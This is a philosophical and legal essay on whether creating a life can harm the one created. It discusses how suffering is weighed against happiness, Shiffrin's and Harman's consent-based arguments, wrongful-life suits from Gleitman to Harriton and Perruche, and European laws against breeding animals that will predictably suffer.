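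Giving up altogether on a common scale for happiness and suffering would have strange results. We could call one life better than another only if it had more happiness and no more suffering, or less suffering and no less happiness. Never existing involves no happiness or suffering, so we could not call it better or worse than an ordinary life, or even than a life of constant agony with one moment of pleasure.

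Others give suffering extra weight. An essay published by Philosophy Press argues that the best pleasures do not offset the worst pains of similar length, since almost everyone would give up the pleasure to avoid the pain. It adds that an injury can happen in a second and last a lifetime, while no benefit comes as quickly and lasts as long.

These observations may show only that the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures, and that harm comes more easily than benefit. If so, there is more suffering to count, and raising *k* as well would count the difference twice. In experiments by Caviola and colleagues, respondents still gave suffering somewhat more weight when it was no more intense than the happiness, which suggests that this difference explains only part of the extra weight.

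On a stricter view, no amount of happiness can outweigh some kinds of suffering. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way dictionaries order words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. We compare lives first by how much extreme suffering they contain, and consider everything else only if they are equal in that respect. Never existing involves no extreme suffering, so on this view any life that contains some is worse than never existing, however happy the rest may be.

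Vinding (2020) argues in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* that reducing extreme suffering has overriding priority. He asks us to imagine meeting someone in torment whom we could save. Walking past to pursue some other aim would seem as wrong as anything could be, and the case for helping seems even stronger if we imagine being that person. He then asks why it should matter who is suffering or how close to us they are.

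The example gives us a powerful reason to help, but it does not show that one day of torment spoils a whole life. A woman who survives such a day and then has 60 happy years may be very glad she was born. Someone who shares Vinding's view could reply that she is judging when she is no longer in pain, and that during the torment she would have given up all 60 years to make it stop. The disagreement is partly about which of her judgements we should trust. People in extreme pain can hardly think about anything else, which is a reason to doubt their judgement of their whole life, but people who have recovered may no longer be able to imagine what the pain was like.

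Lexical views, on which some suffering outweighs any amount of happiness, also need a threshold for how bad that suffering must be. A minute of suffering just above the threshold could then make a life miserable, even though ten years of suffering just below it would not. Defenders can make the threshold vague or place it where pain becomes unbearable. *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2023) includes an essay on the variety of possible views between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering.

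These positions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same life. Suppose Clara will have 60 years of happiness and 25 years of suffering, including one day of unbearable pain.

| Weight of suffering | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to happiness (*k* = 1) | 60 − 25 = 35 | Worth living |
| One and a half times (*k* = 1.5) | 60 − 37.5 = 22.5 | Worth living |
| Three times (*k* = 3) | 60 − 75 = −15 | Miserable |
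| Lexical priority for unbearable pain | One day of it outweighs any happiness | Miserable |

Clara's life stops being worth living when *k* reaches 2.4, which is within the range that Caviola and colleagues found. So two careful people could agree on every fact about her life but disagree about whether it was good enough to start. Amy's life is much less sensitive to *k* because she suffers for only six months, but a lexical view would rule it out too if she had unbearable pain in any of those months. If she had only ordinary illness and sadness, the lexical view would allow her life, though a no-suffering rule would forbid it.

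### Pain that is part of a good

The calculations treat happiness and suffering as separate amounts, as if we could remove one without changing the other. We could remove a toothache from a holiday this way, because the pain contributes nothing to the good and the traveller would be better off without it. The same is true of many worse pains. Benatar asks what use there is in the final stages of cancer, or what use there was in kidney stones for most of human history.

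Other pain is useful. The pain of a burn teaches a child to avoid the stove, and her life might go worse if she couldn't feel it. Benatar replies that useful pain is still bad in itself, and that our lives would be better if we could get the benefit without the pain. He adds that such pain may sometimes be much more severe than is needed to get our attention.

Rivka Weinberg thinks people like Viktor Frankl value the pain itself. Frankl was a psychiatrist who survived the Nazi camps, and she says he did not regret the experience, because it deepened his understanding of the meaning of life. Benatar gives the same answer here, that Frankl's life would have been that much better if he could have gained the same understanding without the camps. This is convincing because we can easily imagine someone reaching that understanding in another way.

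It is less convincing about grief. Taking away a widower's capacity to grieve would also change his marriage, because being vulnerable to his wife's loss was part of loving her. Effort can be similar. A climber who takes a helicopter to the summit gets the view, but she doesn't achieve what she would have by climbing. Learning is a mixed case, since struggling with a proof may be part of coming to understand it, but being ridiculed by a teacher is not.

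Benatar can still say that grief is bad in itself, and that it is sad that love exposes us to it. But this doesn't entitle him to remove the grief and keep the love when he imagines how much better a human life might have been. That life may not be possible, or may contain different goods altogether. A pain can also be part of a good and still be harmful. Grief that lasts for decades and ruins everything that follows can outweigh the love it came from.

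The distinction also affects how Amy compares with Bobby, who never suffers and so can never grieve for a friend. If he is as happy as Amy, he must have other goods that make up for whatever he misses as a result. It would be a mistake to imagine Amy's life without the six bad months and assume that the rest would stay the same.

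## Harm imposed without consent

In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), the philosopher of law Seana Shiffrin asks what entitles anyone to impose the evils of a life on a person who never agreed to them. The question applies even to a life as good as Amy's.

### Shiffrin's argument

Suppose a rescuer can save an unconscious woman's life only by breaking her arm. Nearly everyone thinks he may do so without waiting for her to wake up. But he may not break her arm to raise her IQ by twenty points, even if the gain would outweigh the injury. Saving her life spares her a greater harm. The extra intelligence is what Shiffrin calls a pure benefit, a good that neither removes nor prevents a harm.

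Her argument about procreation has four premises:

1. It can be permissible to cause someone serious harm without her consent when this spares her a greater harm.
2. It is not normally permissible to cause someone serious harm without her consent merely to give her a pure benefit.
3. Creating someone causes her serious harm without her consent, since every human life includes such things as illness, loss and death.
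4. Creating someone spares her nothing, since nothing bad happens to a person who never exists.

It follows that people who create others can't appeal to the justification that the rescuer had.

Shiffrin's best-known example is about a rich man, Wealthy, who wants to give money to the already well-off people of a neighbouring island. He can't visit or contact them, so he flies over and drops cubes of gold worth $5 million each, taking care to avoid people but knowing that he may hit someone. Most islanders are delighted, but one cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. Unlucky admits that he is better off on balance. Shiffrin thinks he still has a complaint and that Wealthy owes him something for the injury.

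Later versions of the story change details that matter. In DeGrazia's version, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism*, the donor drops the gold on a crowded place where he is very likely to injure someone, so he looks more reckless than Wealthy. In *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, Vance imagines a helicopter dropping gold bars on impoverished children. The money might save them from hunger or disease, so it isn't clearly a pure benefit, and the example is a poor test of premise 2.

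Shiffrin concludes that having a child is morally problematic even when the child's life is good, and that it can make the parents liable for the harms in that life. She doesn't conclude that procreation is always wrong, though antinatalists often cite her and other writers have used her argument against creating sentient AI. She allows that an act can impose harm without consent and still be permissible, and that procreation may be a special case. Pummer would say that Amy has a *pro tanto* complaint, and Shiffrin adds that the complaint may entitle Amy to a remedy.

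### Harm without being worse off

Premise 3 seems false if harming someone means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been, because Amy would otherwise not have existed. Harman (2004) rejects that account of harm in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* and holds that an action harms a person if it causes her pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if that person would not have existed without the action.

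The main reason to accept the comparative account is that a surgeon who removes a swollen appendix doesn't seem to harm the patient. Harman thinks the surgeon does harm the patient, by cutting her open and causing her pain, but acts permissibly because the patient would otherwise suffer something worse. *Harming as Causing Harm* (Harman 2009) adds that this harm explains why surgery is a last resort, and extends the list of harms to include disease, disability and discomfort.

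Harman also distinguishes two ways in which benefits can outweigh harms. They can be larger than the harms, leaving the person better off overall, or they can make it permissible to cause the harms. On her view, larger benefits alone don't make it permissible to cause the harms. Preventing a worse harm of the same kind was enough to justify what the surgeon did, but someone who offers only positive goods needs a stronger justification.

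Ordinary procreation passes, in her view, because most people live long and fairly healthy lives, and nobody can create a child who will escape such harms altogether. The 2009 paper turns this into a set of conditions:

- The harm must not be so bad that nothing could justify it.
- The benefits must go to the person harmed, and must be large enough for a harm of that size.
- The benefits don't count if refraining would give similar benefits to someone else.

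Harman therefore rejects any version of premise 2 on which pure benefits can never justify serious harm. On her view, more serious harms require greater benefits, so she can hold that creating Amy is permissible but creating someone with 60 years of happiness and 59 of suffering is not, even if both lives are worth living. She doesn't say how great the benefits must be, so her account can't settle the cases in between.

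The condition that benefits must go to the person harmed rules out creating Albert and Zara, since Zara gets nothing. Applied without exception, it also leads to Different-Lives Antinatalism, which Pummer rejects as too extreme.

Harman seems to have changed her mind about whether the parents' interests can help justify the harm. In 2004 she thought it might matter how tragic it would be for a woman never to raise a child. By 2009 she no longer believed such a loss could help justify the harm, though she admitted it was natural to think so. Counting the loss would also have an odd result, since a couple's first child might then be easier to justify than their second.

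Harman counts an action as causing an event whenever the event would not have happened without it. By that standard, a friend who introduced Amy's parents to each other caused everything bad in Amy's life, and so did her great-grandparents. If causing harm is harming, they all harmed her. This may be acceptable as a claim about reasons, since each of them also caused everything good in her life. But it is a poor guide to who owes Amy a remedy, and Shiffrin's claim about liability needs some way to identify the people responsible.

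### Consent before existence

Nobody can ask Amy for her consent before she exists. Shiffrin accepts that we can sometimes rely on hypothetical consent, the consent a person would give if we could ask. As Vance presents her view, relying on it is easiest to justify when the harm prevents a greater one, is minor, and is temporary or reversible, and when we can take account of the person's values and attitude to risk. But creating a child prevents no greater harm, many of the harms in a life are severe, some are permanent, and the child has no values yet to consult.

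Shiffrin argues that a requirement of consent can apply even to someone who doesn't exist yet. She gives the example of a person who hides a bomb in a kindergarten, with a timer set for seven years. The children it will kill have not been born, but planting the bomb is clearly wrong, partly because it will violate the rights they will have by then.

This shows that an act can wrong someone who comes into existence later. It doesn't show that creating someone is like the bombing, because the children would have existed without the bomb, and the bomber destroys lives that were already under way. Unlucky also already had a life, which Wealthy could have left alone. Asking people's permission protects their authority over their own lives, and creating Amy doesn't override hers, because she has no life to govern until she is created.

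Even so, Amy will have to live with the results of a decision she had no part in, and she can't hand her life back as Unlucky could hand back the gold. Parents who choose a treatment for a baby are also deciding for someone who can't consent, and we expect them to take particular care because the baby can't refuse. The impossibility of consent is a better reason to demand such care from people who create others than to forbid them to do it.

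### Endorsing one's life afterwards

Most people are glad to have been born, but Harman offers two cases against the idea that this later approval makes up for the missing consent. In one, a woman becomes pregnant by rape and raises a child whom she loves. Her life is better than it would otherwise have been, even allowing for the trauma, and she doesn't wish the rape had not happened, because then her child would not exist. In the other, a man's imprisonment in a Nazi camp deepens his understanding so much that he doesn't wish the Nazis had left him free. Both victims are better off, but the rapist and the Nazis still wronged them.

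Harman says these acts are wrong partly because the victims did not consent, but also because the experiences were so awful. The acts would still have been wrong if the criminals had foreseen and intended the good results. For example, the Nazis would have acted wrongly even if they had somehow known that prison would improve the man's life and had imprisoned him for his own good.

The cases show that later approval doesn't make an earlier act right. They are less useful for deciding whether creation is wrong, because the rapist and the Nazis acted against people who could have refused and whom they could have left alone. Harman herself thinks benefits sometimes seem to justify harming an existing person without consent, as when an army forces soldiers through a brutal boot camp.

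A person's approval of her life is still evidence that it is good for her, subject to the biases Benatar described. Parents who predict that their child will be glad to exist therefore have a reason to think they are not creating a miserable life, but some children will prove that prediction wrong. If the uncertain life went badly, as it would in one case out of a hundred, there would be nobody left to approve of anything.

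### Are the goods in a life "mere" benefits?

Premise 2 is most convincing when the benefit is a luxury, like gold for people who already have plenty. Harman reports that Shiffrin's list of benefits includes material enhancement, sensual pleasure, nonessential knowledge and competitive advantage. Sixty years of friendship, love and work seem more important than these. They are all the goods Amy will ever have, and an existing person who lacked them would be very badly off.

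Shiffrin can answer that even a very large benefit can be pure, since nobody goes without friends if nobody creates Amy. That is true, but premise 2 then becomes harder to accept for very large benefits, as a variation on one of Vance's examples suggests. In his story, everyone drops dead at 40 until a man called Barry releases a virus that edits people's genes and gives them, on average, another 80 years. A quarter of them suffer horrific side effects, and Vance thinks Barry acts wrongly. Suppose instead that the only side effect were one broken arm each. Many people would then be inclined to excuse Barry, and Shiffrin could explain this by saying that he prevents the harm of death at 40.

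But death at 40 is bad for these people largely because they would miss the good years that could have followed. Shiffrin would have to say that 80 good years can justify a broken arm when they extend a life but not when they make up a new one. Narveson's point that nobody misses a life she never has gives that distinction some support, but it is less clear that the point is enough to justify it. Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, argues that a general asymmetry between harming and benefiting is hard to defend, and that bringing people into existence can benefit them as well as harm them.

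Parents also impose harms for the sake of pure benefits after their children are born. DeGrazia's examples, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include parents who push a child to excel at music or sport. Vance replies that pure benefits can justify only minor harms, such as making a child do homework, and never a significant risk of disabling ones. If his reply is right, premise 2 still holds as a presumption that gets stronger as the harm gets worse. The reply doesn't support an absolute ban, and Shiffrin didn't propose one.

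### Weinberg: procreation as a risk

Rivka Weinberg starts from the uncertainty of a child's prospects. "When you create somebody, you impose all the risks of life on them," she says in Quartz's *When is it immoral to have children*. In her book *The Risk of a Lifetime* (2016), she asks which risks it would be fair to impose, given that people have a strong interest in having children and that children have a strong interest in good lives. Her method is contractualist, which means that she looks for principles people could reasonably accept from both positions. A review in Public Discourse names the two she arrives at:

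1. *The Motivation Restriction.* People should have a child only if they want and intend to raise, love and nurture it.
2. *Procreative Balance.* It is permissible to impose a risk on one's child if it would not be irrational to accept that risk as a condition of one's own birth, in exchange for permission to have children under the same conditions.

The first principle distinguishes parents from Wealthy, who flies home after dropping the gold. According to *The Risk of a Lifetime* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Weinberg thinks the desire for a relationship of parental responsibility both explains and justifies procreation. Someone who pressed Amy's button out of curiosity and then walked away would violate this principle, however good Amy's life turned out.

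The second principle permits most ordinary procreation. Quartz reports that Weinberg deliberately "errs on the side of permissibility", because reasonable people disagree about which risks are worth taking. The principle also suggests how someone could press the button for the uncertain life and still refuse to create Zara. It might not be irrational to accept a 1 per cent chance of a life of only six bad months in exchange for being allowed to impose the same chance on a child, but it would be irrational to accept the certainty of such a life. The explanation for the unlucky being is that a reasonable person could have accepted the odds it faced, though this doesn't make its life any better.

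Bearing the risks of being born in exchange for permission to have children is not equally good for everybody. Someone who never wants children bears the risks but has no use for the permission. Weinberg can reply that fair rules must reflect people's typical interests, but that is a strange justification to give the particular child who suffers.

Vance thinks the actual risks are too high for procreation to be permissible. He cites US figures, including an 8.5 per cent chance of disabling chronic pain, a 12 per cent chance of being raped and a 29 per cent chance of suffering severe domestic violence. He conservatively estimates that at least a quarter of children will suffer something horrific. This estimate depends heavily on the domestic violence figure. Without it, his other figures for what a child may suffer imply only that the share is between 12 and 32 per cent, depending on how much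 the groups overlap. Vance also accepts that most of these people's lives may be worth living, so his argument depends on the higher standard for starting a life that Bayne gave reasons to doubt.

DeGrazia objects that parents only expose their children to such dangers, as they do when they let them play team sports or ride in a car. This fairly describes violent crime, which other people commit. But parents can be nearly certain that any child will be ill and will lose someone she loves. The person who presses Amy's button knows that she will suffer for six months, so it would be odd to say that he merely exposed her to the possibility. Vance adds that exposure can be wrong too, since no parent should send a daughter to a scout camp where one girl in eight is raped, however much the girls enjoy the camp.

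### What creators owe

An act can be permissible and still create a duty to the person it harms. In Joel Feinberg's example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He does nothing wrong, but he should pay the owner for the damage. Shiffrin's argument supports a similar view of parents. They may be entitled to have a child, but they impose burdens on the child without consent and owe the child help with them.

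Wealthy could hardly refuse to pay Unlucky's medical bills on the grounds that he had given him $5 million. The gold was a gift, and the other islanders got the same gift without a broken arm. By the same reasoning, a good life would not count as compensation for a child's suffering, though the comparison is weaker because nobody gets a human life without some suffering. Perhaps parents meet their obligation for ordinary hardships by giving ordinary care, and owe something extra when a child's life turns out much harder than most.

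Parents can't owe a remedy for every disappointment in an eighty-year life, and Harman's broad notion of causing harm would extend the obligation to matchmakers and great-grandparents. Weinberg's "hazmat theory" offers a way to narrow it. She compares sperm and eggs to hazardous material, and holds that people who control such material are responsible for what comes of it. The friend who introduced Amy's parents had no such control. Courts might set different limits on damages, since the law need not enforce every moral obligation.

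Creators have some duties before the being they create exists. According to Harman, James Woodward argues that people should not do things that will give them moral duties they can't meet. A couple who know they will be unable to look after a child therefore have a reason not to conceive one. Harman thinks this leaves out the most important consideration, the harm to the child, but the two reasons are compatible. Steinbock and McClamrock (1994), in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, also base their case against having children in very bad conditions on a principle of parental responsibility. On any of these accounts, creators should reduce avoidable risks, make sure they can provide care, and arrange for someone else to provide it if they die or run out of money.

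A creator can make up for a harm only if the created being can benefit from the remedy. If Amy develops a painful illness at 30, her creator can pay for treatment, and she has years left to benefit from it. Zara's whole life was six months of suffering, and nothing anyone does after her death can compensate her. People who create uncertain lives could set up a common fund, but it would help only those whose suffering money could relieve or who lived long enough to enjoy something better. The only way to protect the others is to make sure, before creating anyone, that the chance of such a life is low.

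## Wrongful-life suits and bans on painful breeding

The law can respond to a painful life by making someone pay compensation for it or by forbidding people to create it in the first place. Most courts have refused to compensate children for having been born, even when their disabilities are severe. Yet some countries forbid breeders to produce dogs and other animals that will predictably suffer, and these bans can apply even when the animals' lives would be worth living.

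### Who sues, and for what

In a *wrongful birth* suit, the parents typically sue a doctor or laboratory for failing to warn them that their child might have a serious condition. They say that with a proper warning, they would have avoided conceiving or ended the pregnancy. In a *wrongful life* suit, the child sues over the same mistake. Both differ from a suit over a drug that injures a healthy fetus, because the child in these cases could not have been born without the condition.

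Justice Michael Kirby, dissenting in the High Court of Australia's *Harriton v Stephens* (2006), disliked the phrase "wrongful life", which American lawyers first used for suits by healthy children against their fathers over the disadvantages of being illegitimate. He also pointed out that a disabled child who sues is complaining about suffering that a careful doctor could have prevented, not claiming that her existence is wrongful or that her life should now end. But the doctor could have prevented that suffering only by giving her mother a reason not to have her.

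### Comparing a life with nothing

Sandra Gleitman caught rubella (German measles), which can badly damage a fetus, about a month into her pregnancy. Her doctors told her it would not affect the baby, but her son Jeffrey was born seriously impaired. She testified that she would have sought an abortion if she had known the risk. In *Gleitman v. Cosgrove* (1967), the Supreme Court of New Jersey rejected both Jeffrey's claim and his parents'.

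Courts usually set damages by comparing the claimant's position with the one she would have been in without the wrong. If a careless driver breaks a woman's arm, the court compares her life with a broken arm to her life with a sound one. In Jeffrey's case, the comparison would have been between his life and no life at all. Justice Proctor thought that no court could measure a life against "the utter void of nonexistence". Chief Justice Weintraub added that human beings know nothing about nonexistence, so they can't know whether Jeffrey would have been better off never having been born.

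Weintraub's point is weaker than it sounds, because we can see that Zeke's life is miserable by weighing the goods and evils in it, without knowing what nonexistence is like. Proctor's problem is harder to avoid, because a judge who was sure that Zeke's life was miserable would still have to set damages, and the usual method requires a value for nonexistence.

Parents exist whether or not the child is born, so their claims don't raise this problem. New Jersey's judges rejected the Gleitmans' claim partly because they could not weigh the joys of parenthood against its burdens, and partly because they were reluctant to compensate a woman for missing an abortion. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Procanik by Procanik v. Cillo* (1984) describes how the law changed after *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision (since overruled) that recognised a constitutional right to abortion. Parents could recover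 damages for emotional distress from 1979 and for extraordinary medical costs from 1981. But in 1979 the court rejected the child's claim, reasoning that even a life with serious defects is worth more than nonexistence.

Three years later, the Supreme Court of California declined to go that far in *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982). A specialist had tested a girl called Hope Turpin and wrongly reported that her hearing was normal, when she was totally deaf from a hereditary condition. Her parents, who didn't know this, conceived a second daughter, Joy, who was also born deaf. They said they would not have conceived Joy if they had known about Hope's condition.

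The majority doubted that public policy makes life preferable to never being born in every case. California already allowed terminally ill adults to refuse life-prolonging treatment, and some hereditary diseases are so painful and kill so early that people might not agree that such a life is better than none. But the judges refused to compensate Joy for the suffering her deafness might cause. They thought nobody could rationally determine whether being born deaf had injured her, or set fair damages if it had.

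The first of these reasons is hard to reconcile with the majority's view that it was "quite unlikely" a jury would ever find life with deafness worse than never being born. If a jury can confidently conclude that life with deafness is not worse, it can make at least some comparisons of this kind, and it might be equally confident about a child at the other extreme. Two years earlier, California's Court of Appeal had allowed a child with Tay-Sachs disease to seek damages for her pain. The disease causes convulsions and loss of vision and is fatal in childhood, so her life was much closer to Zara's than to Amy's. The ruling in *Turpin* ended claims like hers for pain and suffering, though her case was far stronger than Joy's.

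The leading English case, *McKay v Essex Area Health Authority* (1982), again involved rubella. The defendants misread a pregnant woman's blood tests, and her daughter Mary was born disabled in 1975. According to the High Court of Australia, which reviewed the case in *Harriton*, Lord Justice Stephenson gave five reasons for rejecting Mary's claim:

- The defendants' mistake caused her birth, but not her disabilities.
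- A duty to her would have been a duty to end her life, which conflicts with the sanctity of life.
- Doctors could become liable for trivial abnormalities.
- Children could sue their mothers for not having an abortion.
- Nobody can assess damages by comparing a disabled life with nonexistence.

The first four reasons have fairly good answers. One Australian judge observed in *Harriton* that doctors seldom cause their patients' illnesses but can still be liable when reasonable care would have prevented or cured them. A duty to warn a mother doesn't require a doctor to end anyone's life, because the decision remains hers. Courts could exclude claims over trivial abnormalities by requiring a claimant's condition to be extremely bad. California's legislature ruled out suits against parents by statute. Only the fifth reason, the missing comparison, seems to come from the nature of the claim itself.

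In Australia in 1980, a doctor wrongly assured Olga Harriton, who had a fever and a rash, that she did not have rubella. Her daughter Alexia was born blind, deaf and intellectually disabled, with spasticity, and will need constant care all her life. When Alexia sued, both sides agreed that the doctor had been negligent and that Olga would have ended the pregnancy if he had advised her properly. The High Court nevertheless rejected Alexia's claim by six votes to one. Justice Crennan, who gave the leading judgment, held that a life with disabilities cannot be compared with nonexistence, so Alexia could not prove that she had suffered any damage.

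There was no trial, because the parties had agreed the facts in order to settle the legal question first. The judges had a list of Alexia's disabilities but very little evidence about how much pain she felt or what she enjoyed. One judge in the lower appeal court thought the agreed facts were too thin to show that she would have been better off unborn. That doubt was reasonable, since we can't tell from a list of diagnoses whether someone's life is miserable. But it was a reason to hold a trial, and Kirby thought that deciding the case without one risked an injustice to Alexia.

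### Paying for care without settling the question

Although *Turpin* denied Joy compensation for suffering, it allowed her to claim the extraordinary cost of special teaching, training and hearing equipment. The majority relied on the rule that if a wrongdoer harms someone but also benefits the same interest, the court subtracts the benefit from the damages. Being born exposed Joy to distress but also enabled her to love people and enjoy things, and nobody can say what remains when one is subtracted from the other. But her bills affect her finances, and the majority thought the defendants' mistake had given her no financial benefit to subtract.

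Costs are also easier to measure than suffering because they have a natural baseline. If Joy had never existed, nobody would have bought hearing equipment for her, so the cost would have been zero. We can agree on that without deciding whether nonexistence is better or worse than life.

Justice Mosk, who would have allowed both kinds of damages, thought it inconsistent to award one and refuse the other for the same wrong. His objection is hard to answer. If Joy's bills count as a loss because she would have had none had she not been born, her distress seems to count as a loss for the same reason. And if the good things in her life might offset the distress, her future earnings might offset the bills, since she would not have had those either.

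The Supreme Court of New Jersey followed California in 1984 but gave a more candid reason. Peter Procanik's mother had rubella while pregnant, but her doctor misread the test and told her she was immune. Peter was born with damaged eyes, heart disease and hearing defects. His parents missed the two-year deadline for suing because, they alleged, their lawyer told them they had no case. The court held that Peter could recover his extraordinary medical expenses but nothing for his suffering. The majority said that they based their decision on "the needs of the living" and that it did not imply that nonexistence was preferable to his life.

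In both Peter's case and Alexia Harriton's, a doctor wrongly ruled out rubella, the child was born with severe disabilities, and the parents ran out of time to sue, but only Peter's costs were recoverable. The New Jersey judges thought it unjust for a child's treatment to depend on whether his parents were available to sue, as Alexia's did. Washington's highest court had also allowed such costs in 1983, but Kirby listed more than twenty American states that had rejected wrongful-life actions.

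If need justifies the payment, however, it is unclear why only some disabled children should receive it. A child whose mother received perfect medical advice and chose to continue the pregnancy may need the same care as Peter. Need is therefore a better argument for public support than for lawsuits. But lawsuits also encourage doctors to be careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the parents' claims may not do this well enough, since they often expire soon after the birth. The child's claim lasts longer, but most of these children's lives are clearly worth living, so it is difficult to say that the doctor harmed them.

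France allowed wrongful-life suits and then banned them within two years. Nicolas Perruche was born disabled after a laboratory and a doctor failed to detect his mother's rubella. She had said she would end the pregnancy if she was infected. In November 2000 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, ruled that Nicolas himself could claim compensation for the harm resulting from his disability. Disability groups and doctors protested, and in March 2002 Parliament passed a law under which nobody can claim to have been harmed merely by being born. The law also made society responsible for the special lifelong costs of disability, which parents could no longer recover from a negligent doctor.

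The Dutch Supreme Court went further than *Turpin* in 2005. A midwife had failed to arrange genetic tests for a pregnant woman despite a history of chromosomal disorder in the family, and the woman's daughter, Kelly Molenaar, was born with severe disabilities. The court awarded Kelly compensation for her suffering as well as costs. Judges can therefore put a figure on such suffering if they are willing to estimate, as they do for grief and pain in other cases, but an estimate of Kelly's suffering doesn't show that her life was miserable.

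English law distinguishes between children in a way that is hard to defend. Parliament passed the Congenital Disabilities (Civil Liability) Act 1976 in response to the thalidomide disaster (Purshouse and Cave, *Fifty years of the Congenital Disabilities (Civil Liability) Act 1976*, 2026). The Act bars wrongful-life claims like Mary McKay's for children born from July 1976 onwards, but it allows a child to sue over something that affected a parent's ability to have a normal, healthy child.

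Mondaq's *A statutory right to wrongful life compensation* discusses *Toombes v Mitchell*, a case from late 2020 in which a disabled woman used this provision to sue over advice her mother had received before conceiving. The UK Human Rights Blog's *“Wrongful Life” Revisited* (2021) reports that correct advice would have led her mother to conceive a genetically different child. The defendant argued that this made it in substance a wrongful-life case. Mrs Justice Lambert treated the question as one of statutory interpretation and allowed the claim to proceed. A child can therefore sue if good advice would have prevented her conception, but not if it would have led her mother to end the pregnancy, although she would not have been born in either case.

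### How bad must a life be?

The philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a test for the comparison that most courts have refused to make. In *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming* (1986), he proposed that creating someone wrongs her only if nonexistence would be rationally preferable to her life. We can imagine someone who cares only about the child and must choose for her between that life and nonexistence. If nonexistence is the rational choice, the child has a claim. Zeke and Zara would have a claim, but Amy and Joy Turpin would not.

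This is close to asking whether the life would be miserable, and it avoids Weintraub's difficulty because nobody has to say what nonexistence is like. In *Protecting the Unconceived*, an article on reproductive technology, Peters also regards the comparison with nonexistence as valid in theory and even useful. He notes that, on the traditional analysis, a technology that unavoidably exposes children to injury doesn't harm them unless their lives are worse than nonexistence.

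"Rationally preferable" could mean that it would be reasonable to prefer nonexistence, or that it would be unreasonable not to. The difference matters for Clara, because whether her 60 happy years outweigh her 25 years of suffering depends on how much weight suffering gets. Since reasonable people disagree about that, she might have a claim on the first reading but would not on the second. A court would probably choose the second reading, because it would otherwise hold a doctor liable for a life that many reasonable people would be glad to have.

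The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock would require the child to show less. She thinks it can be wrong to create someone whose life would lack a decent minimum of the things that make living a good, even if that life would not be worse than nothing. In a passage that Peters quotes at the start of his article, John Stuart Mill similarly called it a crime against a being to give it life without "at least the ordinary chances" of a desirable existence.

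A decent minimum could explain why many people hesitate to create a life with 60 years of happiness and 59 of suffering. If suffering and happiness have equal weight, Feinberg's test gives that person no claim, because her life is just worth living. Steinbock could say that so much suffering leaves her below the minimum. We would then measure her life against a standard, which would also avoid the comparison with nonexistence on which Alexia Harriton's suit failed.

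Steinbock's standard needs some basis, and if that basis is what is normal, the standard would rise as lives improve, like Purdy's. Suing under it would also be awkward, because the person may be glad to be alive and would still have to say that someone should not have created her. The standard is therefore easier to defend as a limit on what prospective parents should do than as a basis for suing them afterwards.

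### Laws against painful breeding

Some animal-welfare laws set such a limit. Section 11b of Germany's Animal Welfare Act forbids breeding vertebrates if breeders' knowledge gives reason to expect certain inherited defects. The main clause covers offspring whose body parts or organs are missing, deformed or unfit for their normal use, if this causes "pain, suffering or harm". Other clauses cover inherited behavioural disorders that involve suffering, and animals that can't have normal contact with their own kind without pain or avoidable suffering.

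An official who applies this test has to predict whether the offspring will have a defect that hurts or harms them, but doesn't have to decide whether they would be better off never existing. A flat-faced dog may struggle to breathe on hot days and still enjoy ten years of food, walks and company. Its life may well be worth living, so it would have no complaint under Feinberg's test, but section 11b can still forbid breeding such a dog.

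The main clause of Germany's ban applies to suffering that comes from an inherited defect, and what counts as a defect depends on how animals of that species normally function. The ban doesn't cover all suffering, since every dog will be ill or frightened at some time and people in Germany may still breed dogs. It also exempts animals that are necessary for scientific purposes, so a researcher may be allowed to breed mice with a painful hereditary disease, although a hobbyist may not.

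Section 11b must also cover uncertain outcomes, since a breeder can rarely be sure how a litter will turn out. In 2009 Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled in favour of a breeder of crested ducks, whose feathered crests are associated with defects of the skull and brain. The court read the law as then worded to require that harm be more likely than not. Legislators changed the wording in 2013, partly to make the ban easier to enforce. A more-likely-than-not standard would let someone press the button for the uncertain life as often as she liked, since each press carries only a 1 per cent chance of misery. Such a standard is therefore a poor safeguard when many people each take a small risk.

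Norway's Animal Welfare Act has a broader test. Section 25 forbids breeding that passes on genes that influence animals' "physical or mental functions in a negative way", and breeding that reduces their ability to behave naturally. The country's largest animal-protection society used it to sue the Norwegian Kennel Club, two breed clubs and several breeders over English bulldogs and Cavalier King Charles spaniels. Bulldogs often have trouble breathing. Many cavaliers develop heart disease, and some have skulls too small for their brains, which can cause severe pain.

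In January 2022 the Oslo District Court held that breeding cavaliers or bulldogs was unlawful. An appeal court agreed about cavaliers later that year but allowed bulldog breeding to continue, and the Supreme Court reached the same result in October 2023. The breeds seem to have been treated differently because bulldog breeders still had a reasonable prospect of producing healthier dogs within the breed, while disease was so widespread among cavaliers that breeders would have to cross them with other dogs to avoid it. Much therefore depended on whether breeders had a healthier alternative and were using it, rather than on whether a typical cavalier enjoys its life.

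The European Union has been preparing similar rules. The European Commission proposed a regulation on the welfare of dogs and cats in December 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025, which both sides then had to approve formally. The agreed text would prohibit breeding for exaggerated physical traits that carry a high risk to an animal's health. It would also prohibit mating close relatives, such as siblings or a parent and its offspring, which makes inherited disease more likely. Both prohibitions apply to the breeder's choice of parents, so an inspector could enforce them before any offspring suffered.

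Someone who holds the total view might object that such a ban prevents good lives, such as the life of a cavalier that would have been happy on balance. The objection is weak if the breeder produces a healthier dog instead, although the cavalier does not benefit, because it would never exist (the non-identity problem). The objection is stronger if breeders respond by producing fewer dogs.

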